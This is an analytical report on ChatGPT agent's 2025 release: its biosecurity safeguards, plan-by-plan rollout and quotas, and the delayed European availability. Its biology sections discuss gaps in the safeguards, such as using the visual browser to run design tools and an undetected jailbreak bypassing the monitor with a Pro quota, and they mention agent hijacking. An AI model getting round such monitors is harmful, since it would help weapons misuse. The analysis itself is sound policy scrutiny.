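OpenAI had reason to worry about what an agent could do in biology, as well as what it might tell a user. Its January tests of Operator included tasks that used biological websites. In all ten attempts at one task, Operator logged in to a DNA supplier's site with the testers' credentials and reached the page for uploading an order. It succeeded at only 1% of the full set of tasks, partly because it made mistakes reading long DNA sequences from screenshots.

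ChatGPT agent could avoid that problem by handling text directly in its text browser and terminal. OpenAI also listed "agent hijacking and tool misuse" among the weaknesses that someone might exploit to develop a biological weapon. It used this analysis to choose countermeasures but did not publish a list matching each weakness to a safeguard, so some of the ordinary limits could also have served biosecurity.

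The terminal restrictions are one possible reason the agent could not run a biological design tool in SecureBio's tests, since a terminal that can fetch only images and certain datasets cannot download most software. But OpenAI did not give a cause, and SecureBio tested a special version that may not have had the same network rules as the public one.

OpenAI also came close to linking terminal access with its capability ratings in May. When it explained why the o3 version of Operator was below High in biology, cybersecurity and AI research, the three areas of the Framework, it mentioned that the model had no direct access to a terminal. A terminal is more obviously useful for cybersecurity and AI research than for biology, where OpenAI relied on tests in which Operator did worse than o3.

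The terminal restrictions would have had a gap as a biosecurity measure because they did not apply to the visual browser. A user could still have asked the agent to operate a design tool on a website. OpenAI also let the terminal download commonly used government datasets, and did not say whether it had excluded government collections of genetic sequences, which include some of the main public ones. The biology monitor would have been a more direct safeguard because it checked what the agent was trying to do with any external tool.

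Blocking websites could have been more useful, since the agent can't place an order on a DNA supplier's site if it can't visit it. The help page's reference to "security, safety, and compliance" is broad enough to cover these suppliers. The system card's description of blocked sites as associated with harmful or illegal activity fits less well, because DNA suppliers are legitimate businesses. OpenAI has not published the blocklist, so it is unknown whether the agent could visit their sites.

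## Which subscribers got the agent first

OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent to subscribers on its most expensive individual plan on 17 July 2025, and to those on two cheaper plans over the following week. OpenAI said high demand had delayed the release to the cheaper plans. Enterprise and education customers waited until August, and free users apparently never got it.

The High designation probably did not determine the order in which subscribers got the agent. OpenAI had also released Operator and deep research first to subscribers on its most expensive plan, although it treated neither as High. Three weeks after launching the agent, OpenAI began giving free users GPT-5, whose reasoning model it treated as High.

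### The rollout plan by plan

Five paid plans eventually included the agent: Pro and Plus for individuals, Team for small groups, Enterprise for larger organisations, and Edu for educational institutions. In its launch post, OpenAI promised access to Pro users by the end of the day, to Plus and Team users over the next few days, and to Enterprise and Edu users in the coming weeks. VentureBeat (2025) reported the prices below at launch.

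| Plan | Monthly price | Agent messages a month | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $200 | 400 | 17 July |
| Plus | $20 | 40 | Due to begin 21 July, complete on 24 July |
| Team | $30 | 40 | Due to begin 21 July, complete on 24 July |
| Enterprise and Edu | Not reported | 40 | 8 August |
| Free | None | None | No record of any |

OpenAI soon delayed the access it had promised Plus and Team users. BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High* (2025) quoted a post in which OpenAI attributed the delay to "higher-than-expected demand" and said these users would begin getting access on Monday, 21 July. By then the agent had reached every Pro user outside Europe, where subscribers on all plans had to wait. BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide* (2025) reproduced a 24 July post in which OpenAI announced that the rollout to Pro, Plus and Team was complete and apologised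 for the delay.

This week-long wait is easy to miss in OpenAI's more permanent documents. In one passage of the launch post, OpenAI told Pro, Plus and Team users that they could switch the agent on "starting today", though the availability section gave the staggered schedule. The release notes list all three plans under 17 July.

In the last entry in those notes, dated 8 August 2025, OpenAI extended the agent to Enterprise and Edu. It had added nothing about free users by mid-2026, and it has since withdrawn the product. The notes are incomplete, since they also omit the events of 21 and 24 July. But OpenAI would have had good reason to advertise free access to a product that otherwise cost at least $20 a month, and no source reports that it did.

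### Whether demand explains the wait

The agent was probably expensive to run, because a single message could start a long job. A BGR writer with a Plus subscription asked it to find a half-marathon and a marathon in Europe no more than two weeks apart, with travel between them. It worked for 23 minutes on OpenAI's remote computer and returned eight half-marathons and seven marathons. When he pointed out that it had not checked whether the races were sold out, it corrected this in about a minute. The two messages used a twentieth of his monthly allowance.

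Pro users could each start 400 agent jobs a month. If many of them tried the agent at once, OpenAI could easily have run short of computing capacity before extending access to the much cheaper plans.

The explanation still comes from OpenAI itself and reflects well on the company. OpenAI published no figures on how many people used the agent or how many it had expected, and it did not say what had run short.

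When OpenAI published the launch post, it had already decided to serve Pro users before Plus users, and it could not yet know how popular the agent would be. The extra demand therefore explains only why "the next few days" turned into a start on Monday and a finish on Thursday.

A late problem with the biology safeguards is a poor alternative explanation for the delay in Plus access. Pro and Plus users got the same agent, and Pro users could send it ten times as many messages. If OpenAI had found a serious flaw in its safeguards after the launch, it would have had more reason to suspend Pro access than to finish the Pro rollout while Plus users waited.

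The quotas also look like a way of rationing an expensive service. OpenAI set the message allowances for the two individual plans, Plus and Pro, in exact proportion to their prices. Dividing each plan's price by its allowance gives 50 cents a message for both, and 75 cents for Team, although the subscriptions also covered much else. Users who reached their limit could buy more messages with credits.

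### Whether staged release was a biology safeguard

The High designation could have led to a rollout like this one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists "iterated deployment to wider user groups" and rate limits as possible safeguards against malicious users. Both appear under trust-based access, which depends on who the users are.

OpenAI did not use the order in which plans got the agent or the message quotas in its public case for the agent, and it mentioned neither when it explained in the system card why it considered the remaining biological risk acceptable. In the public case, OpenAI used "access control" to mean protection against theft of the model.

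The system card mentions rate limits once, as an example of the "protective measures" that users must not bypass, so OpenAI evidently considers them some kind of protection. But that sentence is in the part on ordinary product risks and describes a rule that applies to all of OpenAI's services.

OpenAI had already announced the order of the plans and the quotas in its launch post, so secrecy does not explain why the biology section omits them. OpenAI left some details out of that section because they might help attackers, but if it had been relying on the order and quotas to prevent biological misuse, it could have said so without revealing anything new.

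The message quotas are hard to interpret as a biology safeguard, because Pro, the plan that got the agent first, also allowed the most probing. Over three months, a plausible length for the slow attack that OpenAI expected, a Pro user could send 1,200 messages and a Plus user 120, without buying extra.

A low quota would also add little protection as long as the monitoring worked. If each dangerous request had a one in ten chance of being flagged, a Plus user who used a whole month's allowance on such requests would have about a 1.5% chance of avoiding every flag, so reviewers would probably have a reason to look at the account before the quota ran out.

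The quota would matter more to someone with a jailbreak that the monitor could not detect. Forty messages a month would slow that person down, especially if each answer led to several more questions. But a Pro subscription would remove most of that limit, and buying credits could make up for what remained.

OpenAI did not describe any vetting of Pro subscribers. The price might deter some casual troublemakers, and payment can help identify a customer, which is one purpose of the Framework's identity checks. But a person prepared to spend three months on a biological weapon could presumably find the $600 for a subscription over that time, and paying it is not evidence of good intentions.

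Enterprise and Edu customers came last in the July 2025 launch, although they should have come first if OpenAI had ordered the plans by trust. The Framework lists "trusted customer relationships" as one way to establish that users are trustworthy. OpenAI could learn more about an organisation with an Enterprise contract than about someone who had just bought Pro online. It later required institutions to have a service agreement before they could join its special access programme for biologists.

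A better argument for starting with Pro is that it cost ten times as much as Plus and presumably had far fewer subscribers, so fewer people could have exploited a weakness in the first days. A small group would also have let OpenAI see whether its reviewers could keep up with the monitor's flags before many more users got access.

The Framework suggests assessing this kind of staged release through "careful monitoring to detect instances of abuse". OpenAI scheduled four days between the launch and the start of Plus and Team access, and finished the rollout to both plans within a week. In that time it could notice a jailbreak spreading on social media or an overloaded review queue, but any trial period for biology was too short to observe the slow attack on which OpenAI had based its safeguards.

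### How OpenAI released Operator and deep research

OpenAI had used the same order for both products that it combined into the agent. It launched Operator on 23 January 2025 only for Pro users in the United States. "To ensure a safe and iterative rollout, we are starting small", it wrote in *Introducing Operator* (2025). It planned to add Plus, Team and Enterprise users once it was confident that Operator was safe and usable at scale.

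OpenAI rated Operator Low for biological threats at the time, so its cautious launch did not depend on a High designation. The company was worried about an experimental product that could make purchases and send emails, and it had the same concerns about ChatGPT agent, which could do more and make more serious mistakes. If safety was one reason OpenAI began with Pro subscribers in July, the concern need not have been biological.

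OpenAI had promised wider access to Operator, but delivered it only with ChatGPT agent. Plus subscribers had waited almost six months for a browser agent when ChatGPT agent launched, and they got access within a week. OpenAI therefore brought its first product rated High to the $20 plan much faster than Operator, which it had rated Low.

The launch post is evidence against the idea that the designation narrowed the audience. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that "broader user reach" contributed to the agent's higher overall risk. OpenAI responded by adding safeguards and kept the broader reach.

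OpenAI also released deep research in stages, but at a different pace. Pro users got it first, on 2 February 2025, with up to 100 queries a month. *Introducing deep research* (2025) called it "very compute intensive" and explained that longer research needed more computing. Plus and Team users would get it next, followed by Enterprise. OpenAI expected to reach Plus users in about a month if its safety checks continued to meet its standards.

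OpenAI gave cost and safety as its reasons for caution with a model it had rated Medium under the old version of the Framework. It used the first weeks to work on its infrastructure, monitor the limited release and do more testing.

Plus users got deep research on 25 February, 23 days after Pro users. AIwire's *OpenAI Expands Access to Deep Research* (2025) reported that Team, Edu and Enterprise users got it at the same time as Plus users. Each of these four plans allowed 10 queries a month, while OpenAI raised the Pro allowance to 120. BGR's *ChatGPT Deep Research Rolls Out To More Premium Plans* noted that the expansion did not include Operator.

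On 24 April, OpenAI raised the limits on deep research to 250 queries a month for Pro and 25 for the other paid plans, the same ten-to-one ratio as the agent's quotas three months later. It also gave free users five queries a month, 81 days after deep research launched.

OpenAI said it could raise the limits on deep research because a lightweight version, based on the smaller o4-mini, cost less to run. Users who reached their limit on the full version switched to the lightweight one automatically. Computing cost therefore clearly affected who could use deep research and how often. OpenAI's release notes for ChatGPT agent list no comparable lightweight version, which may be why free users never got the agent.

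### How OpenAI released later High models

GPT-5 is the most useful later comparison because OpenAI released it three weeks after the agent, on 7 August 2025, and used the same biology monitoring models. Crouse (2025) reported in *GPT-5 Brings Multimodal and Context-Aware AI to Developers and Businesses* that the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans included GPT-5 from the first day. Enterprise and Edu customers were to get it a week later. BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* quoted OpenAI's warning that GPT-5 might take a few days to reach all free users.

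Free users got GPT-5 one day before Enterprise and Edu customers got ChatGPT agent, but not every answer they received came from a model designated High. OpenAI's router chose between gpt-5-thinking, which had that designation, and a faster model, gpt-5-main, so a free user who asked a simple question might have received an answer only from gpt-5-main.

Beebom's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5, Makes It Free for All ChatGPT Users* reported that the full reasoning ability would reach free users slowly. No source gives the date when all free users had it. They also had a limited number of queries before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model, and VentureBeat noted that OpenAI had not defined the limit at launch.

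OpenAI staged and rationed access to gpt-5-thinking, its High reasoning model, but did not make people pay for it. If OpenAI had thought the High designation required a paid plan, it would have had to keep the model from free users. It reserved GPT-5 Pro for more expensive plans, but that was gpt-5-thinking with additional parallel computing, so the obvious difference was again the cost.

By 2026, OpenAI was treating even its everyday models as High. It described GPT-5.5 Instant as the first of its Instant models, the fast ones for ordinary chat, to be treated as High in biology and cybersecurity. On 6 August 2026, it replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with two versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol and Luna, and treated both as High in biology and chemistry. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), Plus and Pro users got Sol, while users on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, got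 a new default model, apparently Luna, the smaller of the two.

A year after the agent's launch, OpenAI was giving free users a model with stronger published evidence for its High designation than the agent had. Sol and Luna each exceeded the company's indicative score on three of four tests relevant to the High threshold in biology. The agent's system card gave no such scores for biology.

ChatGPT Work launched in the same summer and on the same family of models, but OpenAI restricted it by plan. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reported that Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers got it on 9 July, and that Plus and Business (the later name for Team) subscribers followed within days. The article did not mention free access. The product could work on a project for hours, and OpenAI charged for it by usage.

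| Release | High in biology? | First plans | Later plans | Free users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | No | Pro, in the US only | None until ChatGPT agent | No |
| Deep research, February 2025 | No | Pro | Other paid plans after 23 days | After 81 days, with a cheaper version |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Yes | Pro | Plus and Team within a week, Enterprise and Edu after 22 days | No record of access |
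| GPT-5, August 2025 | Yes, for its thinking model | Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Enterprise and Edu due a week later | From launch, with limits |
| ChatGPT Work, July 2026 | Yes | Pro, Enterprise and Edu | Plus and Business within days | None reported |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | Yes | Free, Go, Plus and Pro | None announced | From launch |

OpenAI released its agents in stages, by paid plan, both before and after it began treating models as High. It opened the two general chat releases to free users even though they had the same designation. Access varied with the type of product, and agents that run for many minutes or hours probably cost much more to serve than an ordinary conversation.

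The timing of access for Enterprise and Edu customers is further evidence that OpenAI did not base the order on trust. They got deep research at the same time as Plus subscribers, had to wait for the agent and GPT-5, and were among the first to get ChatGPT Work. This could be because some products were more ready for large organisations than others, but OpenAI did not give a reason.

The comparisons from 2026 are less informative than the one with GPT-5, because by then OpenAI had another year of experience with its biology safeguards. It might have needed a staged release at first and later found that it didn't. That explanation is less convincing for GPT-5, which came so soon after the agent.

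### What could still link the designation to the rollout

The full Safeguards Report for the agent is internal, so the Safety Advisory Group may have discussed the plans or recommended a small start without the public knowing. That advice would have matched what the product and finance teams probably wanted anyway. The designation might then have been one of several reasons for the schedule, which would have looked the same to subscribers.

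The designation could also have contributed to the July delay indirectly. Each new user added work for the biology monitor and the human reviewers, and the shortage behind the delay may have been in either. The GPT-5 launch three weeks later makes this less likely, because OpenAI extended the same kind of monitoring to free users.

The quotas and the order in which the paid plans got the agent were standard for an OpenAI agent, by the test used for the other features. OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to biology for the further delay to Plus and Team, and no evidence contradicts it. The company never publicly explained why free users did not get the agent. Computing cost is the most likely reason, given how OpenAI brought deep research to free users.

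## Availability by region

At launch, OpenAI withheld ChatGPT agent from subscribers in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The delay lasted about six days, and OpenAI is not known to have given a reason. The High designation is an unlikely cause, because OpenAI had made the same countries wait seven weeks for Operator, which it rated Low for biological threats, and it announced GPT-5 for the whole world at once.

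### How long Europeans waited

In the launch post, OpenAI wrote only that it was "still working on enabling access" for the EEA and Switzerland. The delay did not apply to the United Kingdom, so British subscribers were on the same schedule as Americans.

The hold apparently ended on 23 July 2025, although the evidence for that date is second-hand. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Agent Access Globally* (2025), an article for cryptocurrency investors, relayed an OpenAI post on X saying that Pro users in the EEA and Switzerland now had access and that Plus users would get it over the next few days. BGR also reported, about a week after the launch, that the agent was now available in Europe. An undated Italian article, TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT Agent arriva in Italia*, said it was available worldwide, including in Italy.

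European Pro subscribers lost about six days of access. Plus subscribers in Europe may have lost almost none, because the Plus rollout elsewhere was not due to start until 21 July.

The Bridge Chronicle's *OpenAI Finally Rolling Out ChatGPT Agent for Eligible Users After Week-Long Delay* (2025) contradicts this timeline. It covered the 24 July announcement but described the agent as still unavailable in the EEA and Switzerland "due to compliance and infrastructure updates". No known statement by OpenAI gives either reason. The article also seems to have been out of date about access, so it is a poor authority on the cause of the delay.

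OpenAI's release notes for the agent do not mention the hold or its end. A later version of its help page listed the agent as available in every country OpenAI supported, and to large organisations that kept their data in the EU.

### Whether biology could explain the hold

OpenAI applied the High designation to the model without a regional limit, and its published threat model is not specific to any part of the world. The novices and experts it describes could live in Britain, the United States or France.

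The hold would also have protected Europeans very little. If someone used the agent to turn a respiratory virus into a weapon, an outbreak could spread from a country with access to one without it. Six days is short compared with the weeks or months OpenAI thought an attacker would need.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes a biological reason for the delay in Norway even harder to defend. Under the framework, OpenAI should not have released the agent in the United States unless its safeguards were sufficient, and if they were, the framework gave no reason to delay the release in Norway.

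Poor monitor performance in languages other than English does not seem to explain the regional delay. English-speaking Ireland had to wait with the rest of the EEA, and OpenAI named no other region, English-speaking or not, that had to wait.

The designation could have indirectly affected availability in Europe if OpenAI's lawyers wanted more time to check whether its biology monitoring and account reviews were acceptable under European privacy law. No source reports that they did. OpenAI had already been running an early version of the monitor on o3, and it announced no delay for any region when it introduced o3 in ChatGPT in April 2025.

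### Which European rules might have mattered

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies throughout the EEA. It requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, to collect no more than they need, and to assess in advance any plans that pose a high risk to people's rights.

An agent raises more of these questions than an ordinary chatbot does. If a user connected an email account, the agent could read messages from people who had never used ChatGPT. It also took screenshots of the websites it visited, which could show medical results or bank statements. OpenAI kept the screenshots and browsing history until the user deleted the conversation, and for up to 90 days afterward. A limited number of staff and contractors could see this material, for example to investigate abuse.

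OpenAI had reason to be careful. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority had forced it to take ChatGPT offline there for about a month.

The EU's AI Act is the other obvious possible explanation. From 2 August 2025, it required developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models also had to assess and reduce severe risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these duties includes chemical and biological weapons among those risks, so the Act could in principle have made a biological concern matter more in Europe than elsewhere.

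The dates do not support this explanation, because OpenAI opened the agent to Europeans ten days before the duties began. If anything, the Act gave OpenAI a reason to hurry, since models already on the market by 2 August had two more years to comply. OpenAI also wrote in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it was ready to "ramp up" its work in the region.

In the same post, OpenAI described its plans for European data centres as early-stage, which slightly supports the idea that infrastructure was a problem. But it did not build a data centre between 17 and 23 July. At most, it could have assigned existing computers to European users in that time, perhaps after the first rush of demand eased, though it announced the hold before it knew how high demand would be.

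Switzerland and the United Kingdom complicate any simple legal account, because neither is in the EU or the EEA:

| | EEA | Switzerland | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | GDPR | Its own law, similar to the GDPR | Its own version of the GDPR |
| EU AI Act in force | In the EU countries, but not in Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway | No | No |
| Agent withheld at launch | Yes | Yes | No |

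Neither data protection law nor the AI Act alone explains which countries had to wait for the agent. The UK kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, yet British subscribers did not have to wait. The AI Act would explain why they did not, but not why subscribers in Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein did. OpenAI may have found it simpler to prepare those four countries and the EU together, or may have expected the British regulator to respond differently from EU regulators despite the similar rules. These are guesses, but the grouping was not new.

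### How earlier products reached Europe

OpenAI had split its European release of Operator in the same way. Engadget's *ChatGPT's AI agent Operator is now available for most Pro users* quoted the company's announcement that it was opening Operator to the UK, Japan, Brazil and other countries but was "still working on" the EU, Switzerland and some of their neighbours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out Operator to more countries* (2025) dated that expansion to 21 February 2025 and the release in the EEA and Switzerland to 13 March. That was 49 days after the United States got Operator and 20 days after the UK did.

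Deep research differed slightly in that the UK also had to wait. MSPoweruser's *ChatGPT's Deep Search is yet to come to Europe* quoted an almost identical promise from OpenAI that it was "still working on bringing access" to the region. The delay was shorter this time. By 21 February, 19 days after the launch, The Decoder had reported that deep research had recently reached the EU.

Features with no connection to biology also came late to Europe:

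| Release | First available | United Kingdom | EEA and Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and screen sharing in voice chats | 12 December 2024 | Not listed as waiting | Excluded at first |
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | 21 February 2025 | 13 March 2025 |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | Had to wait | By 21 February 2025 |
| Improved memory | 10 April 2025 | 8 May 2025 | 8 May 2025 |
| GitHub connector for deep research | 8 May 2025 | 15 May 2025 | 15 May 2025 |
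| **ChatGPT agent** | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 23 July 2025 |
| **GPT-5** | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 |
| Advertising in ChatGPT | February 2026 | Before August 2026 | 24 August 2026 |

OpenAI treated only the two releases in bold as High in biology. The dates for the agent are those for Pro subscribers.

Some of the delays concerned small changes unrelated to weapons risk. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, in January 2025 the company redesigned the form in which users tell ChatGPT how to address them, and promised it "soon" to the EU, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

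The memory upgrade is the best sign that privacy influenced how OpenAI treated Europe. LatestLY's *OpenAI's Rollout of ChatGPT Memory Improvements to Plus and Pro Users* (2025) reported that OpenAI announced the upgrade on 10 April and finished rolling it out in Europe later. European users had to turn the upgrade on themselves, while users elsewhere who already had memory enabled got it automatically. OpenAI made the same distinction when it extended the upgrade to free users in June. Requiring Europeans to opt in is consistent with concern about consent, though OpenAI did not give this as its reason.

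In June 2025, OpenAI also limited connectors for deep research by region, offering them to Team, Enterprise and Edu customers everywhere but not to Plus and Pro subscribers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. Data protection law is the more plausible explanation for this difference, because an employer that buys the service usually takes on much of the legal responsibility for the data. A shortage of European servers would not explain it, since OpenAI was serving business customers in the same countries. However, OpenAI announced no such exception for business customers when it withheld the agent.

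The timing of connector releases also suggests that reading personal data was not the only issue with the agent. On 24 July, the day OpenAI announced that the agent's rollout was complete, it launched connectors for Canva and Notion but withheld them from Pro users in all three regions. These were simpler tools that read users' files, yet OpenAI had cleared the agent for Europe first. The UK had to wait for the connectors but not for the agent, so OpenAI was evidently not applying one rule to everything that handled personal data.

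The day before the agent's launch, OpenAI extended record mode to Plus users worldwide, even though the feature raised privacy questions because it transcribes meetings and other live conversations. So BGR exaggerated when it wrote that the agent was unavailable in Europe at first "as always with new AI features".

Some news outlets were surer of the cause of the delays than the evidence allowed. MSPoweruser blamed regulation such as the GDPR for the wait for deep research, and blamed regulatory hurdles again in *ChatGPT's Operator, its new AI agent, is yet to launch in Europe*. These explanations are plausible, but they came from the site, not from OpenAI.

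The pattern continued after OpenAI withdrew the agent:

- OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* from 2026 describe a tool that lets ChatGPT operate a Windows computer. OpenAI did not offer it at launch in the EEA, the UK or Switzerland.
- In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. It excluded Pro subscribers in the same three regions but announced no such exclusion for business customers.
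- OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* announced advertising in 31 European markets, six months after the first American test. The EEA and Switzerland together have 31 countries, so this was probably the group that had waited for the agent.

The UK already had the advertisements by then. Digiday's *OpenAI's ads business hits Europe at the six month mark* attributed the slower European launch to the GDPR's rules on consent for personalised advertising. This is again an outlet's explanation, but here the law applies directly to the product.

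### GPT-5 in Europe

GPT-5 was OpenAI's next release with the High designation. OpenAI began releasing it "worldwide" on 7 August 2025 and named no European exception, 15 days after the agent's delayed release to European Pro subscribers. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had by then been in force for five days, so neither those duties nor the High designation was enough to keep a model out of Europe.

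OpenAI's use of words like "worldwide" is not perfectly reliable. On 11 August, it wrote that connectors for Plus and Pro were unavailable in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. Two days later, it announced Gmail and calendar connectors for Plus users "globally", without saying whether the restriction still applied. But OpenAI usually said so when it excluded Europe, and no source reports a European delay for GPT-5.

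GPT-5 also differed from the agent because, as a general chatbot, it could answer most questions without logging in to the user's accounts or taking screenshots of them. If the legal explanation is right and concern about personal data delayed the agent, it is not surprising that GPT-5 avoided a delay.

By the test used for the other features, the regional delay was standard for an OpenAI agent. Operator and deep research had also reached Europe late, but the next High model was not delayed there. OpenAI gave no reason for the earlier delays, and the practice remains unexplained. Data protection is the most plausible reason, given how OpenAI handled memory and connectors, but it does not explain why the UK got the agent early.
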